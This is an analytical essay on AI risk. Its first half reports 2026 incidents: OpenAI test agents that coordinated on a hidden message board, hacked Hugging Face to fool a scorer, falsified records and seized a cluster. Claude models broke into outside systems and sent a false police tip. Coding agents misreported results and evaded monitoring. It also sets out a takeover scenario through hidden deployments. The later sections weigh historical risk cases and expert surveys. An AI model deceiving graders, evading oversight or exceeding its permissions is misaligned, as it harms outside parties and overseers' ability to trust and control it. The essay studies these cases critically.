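Less than four months after METR's assessment window closed, agents at OpenAI came close to doing what METR had described. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned an internal software service into a shared message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They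 ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Dubach added up Hugging Face's daily totals on his blog and got 17,613 actions.

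The agents seem to have done all this to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the right answer to any task without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the operation did not improve their scores.

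Some of their actions along the way are more worrying than the goal. One agent became a coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest of the group. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small, deliberate falsifications of what an agent had done. The agents' written reasoning for these falsifications was always about deceiving the scorer, but a human investigator would have had to rely on the same records.

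A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that it was looking at "clearly infrastructure hacking" and should not join in, and others acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined.

OpenAI took more than a week to find out. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own network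 again, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to begin shutting down the runs, and it later locked away the main model's weights.

The incident therefore showed that the agents had the means to carry out a serious cyberattack, and that OpenAI had given them the opportunity through weak isolation and missing monitors. It also showed a limited motive, since the agents were willing to harm outsiders for a score. It did not show that they could survive a determined effort to remove them. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing who they were, and OpenAI describes no resistance once it began stopping the runs.

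These numbers are precise, but Wijk and colleagues had limited access to the evidence. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also redact non-public information, and they could not run the main model themselves. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack they were investigating. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The broad story is still solid because OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own accounts, but the more detailed claims about what the agents were thinking deserve some caution.

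### A warning or a badly designed test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation, speaking for herself and not for METR. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the attack struck her as "more than 50% of the way" to AI agents seizing control completely. She compared it with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed or look at a file of answers. In the attack, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them.

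Cotra thinks that another jump of this size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months, or by around the end of February 2027. The hidden agents could then recruit newer and stronger models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, they might gain control of the company and of the development of later AI systems. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could seize power. One commenter took her to mean a takeover within six months, but after she expanded the post, another pointed out that the date applies only to the first step, the hidden deployment.

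"More than 50% of the way" is an impression of distance, not a probability. No agreed scale exists for measuring that distance, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. Hiding from people who are looking, corrupting successor models and outmanoeuvring governments all require the stealth and strategic judgement that METR found weak in March. Her point about concealment is stronger. The agents made little effort to hide from people and still went unnoticed for days, so agents that tried to hide might go unnoticed for much longer.

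The other interpretation is that the people who set up the test were to blame. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, argued that OpenAI had rewarded success, deliberately relaxed its security controls and underestimated how the model might succeed. Scientific American asked Alan Woodward, another outside expert, whether this was really "running amok", and he said no. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* thought the attack was easy to detect, used old techniques and should have been stopped. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also used previously unknown flaws, so the point about old techniques is only partly right.

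OpenAI's experiments support some of this. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both effects are large, but OpenAI measured them itself, after the event. A hundredfold reduction can also leave a good deal of risk. If one agent in ten misbehaved under test conditions, a thousand in every million given a similar task would still misbehave after the reduction. The rate in ordinary use should be far lower, because few customers set impossible hacking tasks and let agents work on them for days.

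Some evidence also suggests that tests can make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. A model that misunderstands a safety test may therefore fail it for reasons that would not arise in real use.

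That explanation does not fit the Hugging Face case very well. The instructions for ExploitGym made clear which weakness each agent was allowed to exploit. Agents discussed the restriction at length, wrote that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and went ahead. Agents had already been leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training in May, before this test, and OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run.

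Buckley is right about why the attack happened in July, and OpenAI could probably have prevented it with precautions it already used elsewhere. But the ability to carry it out did not depend on the test being badly designed. Another company could omit the same precautions, or an attacker could remove them. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had good reason to prefer the innocent explanation, yet it called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training.

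None of this reveals a wish for power. How much that should reassure us depends on whether such a wish would have been visible. It probably would have been, at least in part, because the agents wrote quite openly about deceiving the scorer and attacking another company, and it would be odd for them to write about that but leave out a plan to escape. The absence of such a wish from their writing is therefore decent evidence about these models, but it would be much weaker evidence about a model that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

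### Claude on other people's computers

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them a real connection. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to two faults in the models, which disregarded or misread signs that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public library from which most people install Python software.

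Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that each of these cases involved one agent working alone, which did not try to conceal its actions and had no agenda beyond the task. In that respect they are milder than the Hugging Face attack. When Anthropic recreated the situations, newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, down from 82%. That is a big improvement, but the rate is still very high for a situation that has already occurred by accident several times.

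A mistaken belief about the internet connection cannot explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in a test where Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

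Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less dramatic behaviour, some of it from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude. Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data without the required token or payment, and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less severe than the break-ins.

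In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Sending a false tip takes no special ability, so the case is evidence about opportunity, not means. An agent with an ordinary web connection can already act on institutions that never agreed to deal with it, and the people running it may not notice. The motive in these cases was again to complete the task at hand, and Claude did not try to keep the access it had gained.

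All these cases came from the companies' own systems or from formal tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) instead examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%. Some added their changes to the main version of a program without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. One agent deleted a test that it could not get to work, then said it had converted the set of tests.

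Zhang's numbers are the best evidence that misbehaviour also occurs outside strange tests. They also show that most of it is ordinary. An agent that hides a failed test may waste somebody's afternoon, and a tendency to cut corners could cause real damage in a hospital or a power company. But such harms fall far short of disempowering humanity, and nothing in these sessions suggests that the agents were working towards that.

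### People who supply the motive

When a person uses AI to cause harm, the model doesn't need to form a dangerous aim of its own. The best-known example is still the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had their own motive and used the model as one of their tools.

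By 2026 the range of misuse was wider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons. CyberScoop, a security news site, highlighted an espionage campaign by a Russian-aligned group against more than 20 organisations, and a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for producing hacking tools. According to CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers used to have over lone criminals.

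"Removed" is probably too strong. Case studies can show that less skilled people, such as the undergraduates, are now doing things that used to require experts, but not that they have closed the gap with states. States can use the same models and also have money, patience and intelligence services. Still, the premises about ability and access look best supported in this area, because the models in these cases were already on sale and people with bad intentions were already using them.

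Someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. The request is evidence of motive and shows that people do ask for such help, but it doesn't show that this person had a laboratory, the practical skills or a real chance of success. The 2025 biology trial illustrates how much can go wrong between getting a good answer and making an experiment work.

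Anthropic could disrupt these operations because it runs the model and can close accounts. Nobody can cut off access this way once a person has downloaded an open-weight model, so these cases are better evidence of what people attempt than of how well society could stop them. None of the operations came close to causing mass casualties, let alone permanent disempowerment.

### What companies disclose and what readers hear

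Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. They cannot disclose what they have not noticed, and several cases stayed hidden for a long time. Anthropic's first search of its records, in July, found three break-ins. It found the fourth, which had happened in January, only in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic also had not disclosed the false police tip before its October report, according to IANS. Some incidents probably remain undiscovered.

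The companies also decide how much detail to give. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check whether the impact was really minimal. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

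Outside reviewers reduce but don't remove this problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since promised evaluators more access, and its agreement with METR to investigate the break-ins runs for at least eight weeks.

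Other pressures make the danger look larger. A story about a swarm of agents with a secret message board will reach far more people than one about a 2% rate of misleading progress reports. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) is an example of how editors choose stories. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* collects some of the first headlines, including "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" in *The Wall Street Journal* and a reference to *The Terminator* from the Associated Press. The companies' planned share sales may also give them a reason to make their models sound powerful, though Anthropic said it published its misuse report because it had a responsibility to do so. Self-promotion is a poor explanation for some of the other disclosures, since a company does not improve its reputation by admitting that its agents attacked another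 company for days without it noticing.

Even accurate counts can mislead, because the rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on what people count it against.

| What people examined | What they found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's runs with Claude Mythos 5, internet on | 9 with unsanctioned real-world effects in 43 | about 1 in 5 |
| Zhang's real coding sessions | severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 | about 1 in 50 |
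| Anthropic's cyber tests with possible internet access | 3 break-ins in about 141,000 | about 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search of its records | 4 break-ins in about 481 million | about 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of about 25 million, and all four could be correct. Most of the 481 million records came from situations where Claude couldn't reach anyone else's computer, so the last row doesn't show what happens when it can. The institute's 43 runs have the opposite problem, because they tested a strong model on a hacking task with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's wider search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misbehaviour that stayed within its own network.

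In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. This small share doesn't necessarily mean that most agents behaved well. Many may never have found the board, and nearly all of those using it when the attack took off joined in.

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have searched their records and published what they found. This makes them look more accident-prone than their competitors, and they may be. But a company that has published nothing may have safer models or may not have looked for problems.

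## Past dangers that were judged before any harm had occurred

Scientists have several times had to judge a danger before anything had gone wrong, when they had only a theory and some of the parts. They dismissed at least one possibility that proved real and worried about others that never occurred.

### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1945

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said experiments had shown that the hope of releasing the atom's energy was "moonshine", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, was thinking about this remark that autumn when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight, and the energy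 released would grow explosively.

Szilard didn't know which element, if any, could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he asked the British authorities to keep secret. Its examples used beryllium, carbon and hypothetical clusters of neutrons, and the device it described would not have worked. People who doubted him at the time had good reasons. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

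That same month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei break in two when they absorb a neutron, a process now called fission. Szilard heard in January and quickly cancelled his letter. Fission is a good example of a latent capability because the missing material was already in laboratories, and Enrico Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it.

Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction so that Germany would not learn of it. As Szilard later told the story, Fermi first responded "Nuts!" and then explained that he thought the chance was remote, about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

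Yudkowsky counts Fermi's forecast among the failures of experts, but a 10% estimate isn't wrong just because the event happens. Fermi also set up an experiment to find out whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and with a colleague detected the crucial neutrons in a single afternoon in March 1939. The attempt to keep the work secret failed because a French group published first. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that August, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

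The case supports the view that a missing ingredient can turn up suddenly and that events can then move fast, but it does not show that missing ingredients usually turn up. If no suitable element had existed, Szilard's idea would have looked much the same in 1934, and hardly anyone would remember it now.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists working on the bomb also considered whether an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, took the idea seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark attributed to him that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than running this risk.

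In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the answer to whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. They compared this gain with the main loss, the radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because the air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that nuclei would react whenever they collided. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed when the air was extremely hot, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat it that much.

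"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open the distant possibility of some more complicated kind of burning, and called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations."

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this caveat with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released the model. Häggström writes as if the physicists' caveat came before the first nuclear test, but they wrote it a year afterwards. Their calculations from before the test were probably less secure. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then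 rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Häggström's main point, that people went ahead without being sure, therefore still holds despite the mistake about dates.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, removed most of the remaining doubt when they calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to start the reaction.

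The physicists of the 1940s could largely assess the danger in advance because they knew which quantities mattered. When they lacked a measurement, they could use the most dangerous plausible value and see whether the conclusion changed. That method doesn't help with a process nobody has thought of.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

The same problem came up when physicists built more powerful particle colliders. Some people feared that collisions might create a black hole, turn the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter, or set off a collapse of empty space. The main reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

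Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, accepted that such arguments were careful but asked how much confidence they could justify. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose that this is one in a billion, and that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose too that a catastrophe would still be unlikely if the argument were flawed, with a probability of one in a thousand. Then

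P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

An error rate of one in a thousand is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts on dangerous technology make mistakes too. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

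*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) reports that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster.

One of the collider arguments also had a gap. Physicists had put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument had not accounted for the fact that people could observe only a planet that had survived. Anyone who accepts Thomas's objections to the anthropic shadow may doubt that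 this gap mattered much. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

The weak point in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. In the example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million brings the total chance of disaster down to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, then P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low. But most mistakes in a safety argument would not mean the Earth was in danger, and disaster would also require several pieces of speculative physics to be true. A value below 0.15% therefore seems easier to defend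 than they suggest.

Their criticism is strongest against extremely small probabilities. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Geneva collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Human reasoning isn't reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be flawed only one time in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings built their analysis this way. They argued that any black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should still keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that was wrong too, black holes able to destroy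 the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Safety arguments for AI are wrong much more often than one time in a thousand. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran tests believing that their agents could not reach the internet, and both were wrong. We would therefore learn very little from an estimate that the risk from a new model is one in a billion.

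The same doubt applies to arguments for danger. If someone argues that AI will cause an existential catastrophe with 99% probability, but the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the overall probability is about 71%. For estimates in the middle, allowing for a flawed argument can raise or lower the total. If Carlsmith's original figure of about 5% came from an argument with a 50% chance of being badly flawed, the total would be about 2.6% for someone who would otherwise put the risk at 0.1% and 7.5% for someone who would otherwise put it at 10%, and the formula can't be used to determine which of them is right.

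### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that harmless microbes might acquire resistance to antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. Biologists had no theory for calculating the risk and hardly any data.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Many protested, but all observed the moratorium, which was the first voluntary one in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

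The next February, 155 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do. Twenty-one were from the news media, and most of the others were scientists, many of whom wanted to do the research. They debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions.

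*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks and showers. Researchers were to match the level to the estimated risk and, for the riskier experiments, use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. Some experiments still had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The protection was to be strictest at first and change as people learned more.

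*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the US National Institutes of Health came to loosen the recombinant DNA guidelines it had issued in June 1976. European molecular biologists planned to test the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and seeing whether mice became infected. In January 1978 virologists from both continents met at Ascot in England and concluded that growing viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. The revised American guidelines, issued that December, adopted most of their advice and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By early 1980 the Europeans had also found that none of the combinations they tested in mouse cells was as infective as ordinary polyoma DNA.

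Competition, as well as evidence, contributed to the change. The European scientists feared falling behind the Americans, and Americans heard at a public hearing that Europeans were already doing experiments that American rules were delaying. The rules had also already been loosened before the results of the European experiment were complete. The scientists' judgement turned out well, but people under competitive pressure could have made the same decision even if the danger had been real.

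Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By then most of this work was unregulated, and some of it took place in high schools. Had it all been done under strict containment, the clean record might only have shown that the containment worked. The record is much more informative than four years without an AI catastrophe because it covers many separate trials of a fairly stable technique. However, it is mainly evidence about accidents rather than biological warfare, which the organisers had left off the agenda at Asilomar.

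Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the approach taken at the 1975 Asilomar conference would work for later disputes. The scientists doing the research had raised the alarm themselves, somewhat against their own interests, and they reached an agreement before opposing sides had settled into their positions. Berg thought newer controversies often involved economic self-interest and irreconcilable values. AI researchers have also raised the alarm about their own work, but their employers are competing for customers and investors, and the opposing sides have been arguing for years.

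### An epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one of them. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The virus did not spread beyond the base, and the government stopped the campaign in December after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness.

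The alarm was reasonable, because officials had a new virus, a death and a terrible precedent, and a vaccine would have been of little use after an epidemic. Their mistake was easier to see afterwards. They might have limited the harm by making the vaccine but keeping it in storage unless the virus spread. The case shows that precautions can also hurt people, which is easy to forget when the feared outcome is much worse.

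Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out to be minor or non-existent. According to a critical summary by Cambridge Network, they found only four among 88 alleged examples, one of them the swine flu campaign. The number is low largely because they counted a false alarm only if regulators had taken preventive action and there was high confidence that the risk was low. This excluded alarms that regulators had sensibly ignored and those that experts still disputed.

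### Why the cases give no base rate

Of these five possible dangers, only the atomic bomb proved real. Ignition of the atmosphere, disaster at a collider, an accidental plague from recombinant DNA and a swine flu pandemic did not happen. That one-in-five rate is worthless as an estimate for AI, because the cases are not a random sample of the dangers experts have proposed. People remember these cases for their drama, and nobody keeps a list of the frightening ideas that were quickly refuted.

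The conclusion can also depend on who collects the cases. The European Environment Agency acknowledged a gap in its 2001 collection of lessons from early warnings, which did not analyse false alarms. Most of its cases involved warnings that nobody acted on, so a reader could easily conclude that warnings are usually right. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that warns of extinction from AI, retells the story of Szilard, Fermi and the 10%. Someone who wanted to reassure people could instead tell the story of the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

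Even with a fair sample, someone would still have to decide which cases resemble AI. The physicists who studied ignition could write down the energy gained and lost, but nobody has a comparable equation for whether a capable system will seek power or whether people could stop it. Price replies that this difference is one of degree, since the engineers who warned about the shuttle had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise and contested judgements. That is true, and it is a good reason not to ignore the warnings. But the shuttle engineers were predicting the failure of a seal they had designed and could examine. The difference is large enough that success in judging physical dangers is weak evidence of how well experts can judge the danger from AI.

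Evidence from nature also helped in assessing the three scientific fears that did not come true. Cosmic rays had already produced collisions like those in the collider many times, biologists found that genes move between species in the wild, and the general stability of matter counted against a runaway nuclear fire. There is no comparable natural evidence about machines more capable than people.

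Recombinant DNA is probably the closest comparison, because the biologists also had no settled theory and had to learn from small experiments. AI researchers can do some of the same things, such as testing a dangerous ability under containment and loosening the rules if the results are good. But the biologists could rely on a strain of bacteria to behave much the same from year to year, whether or not anyone was testing it.

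## What experts believe and how much their estimates are worth

Past dangers provide no usable base rate for AI, so people who want a probability usually turn to experts. Their estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement, and some is there because the experts were answering different questions.

### What surveys of AI researchers have found

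*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier models, the most capable ones. This suggests that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners, but it measures support for a policy, not how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher could want a slowdown because of hacking or job losses while thinking extinction very unlikely, or could think extinction fairly likely but oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

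A much-quoted figure of 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In June and July 2024 they emailed a random selection of 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

The team sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into about fifty categories. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%. Malicious use led with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

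Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* announced this result and answered that the team's survey "suggests not". That goes too far, because respondents were allowed to name only one worry and may have had others. Splitting the answers across fifty categories also makes every worry look small. Existential risk came up more than twice as often as energy use or environmental damage, and the low counts for those two don't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about them.

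The categories also separate existential risk from related fears. Alignment and control had 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety 1.6%, and disempowerment 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%. This is an upper limit because one answer could fall into up to three categories, and some people who wrote about alignment were probably not thinking of extinction. Even at 12%, most researchers were more worried about something else.

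The answers are also old. The researchers gave them before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer (Tech Brew, 2025). At the time, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The break-ins of 2026 have probably changed some minds.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers for probability estimates since 2016. Its first survey produced the conflicting forecasts of 44 and 121 years that Yudkowsky discussed. Its 2023 survey received responses from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 5% or more.

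The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that framing questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that it used four versions of the question, and that the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other. One oddly worded question is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole result, but this doesn't answer the complaint that all four were about doom.

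The two medians in the AI Impacts survey are also inconsistent. The 10% was for extinction caused by people failing to control advanced AI, which cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, for which the median was 5%. Different researchers answered the two versions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. If a change of wording can double the median, "5%" means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The survey's researchers wrote, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

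### How a 5% risk and a 3% ranking can both be right

A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and be almost certain that AI will fill the next election with fake videos. If asked for her main worry, she may well name the videos, because they are already here and she can picture what to do about them. If every researcher thought as she does, AI Impacts would find a median extinction estimate of 5%, and O'Donovan and colleagues would find nobody who named extinction as their main worry.

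We therefore can't conclude from the 3% that researchers consider the risk negligible, or from the 5% that they are very worried about it. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike probability questions because they hide researchers' uncertainty and treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future. That criticism is fair, but it also rules out using their own survey as a forecast that AI will be safe.

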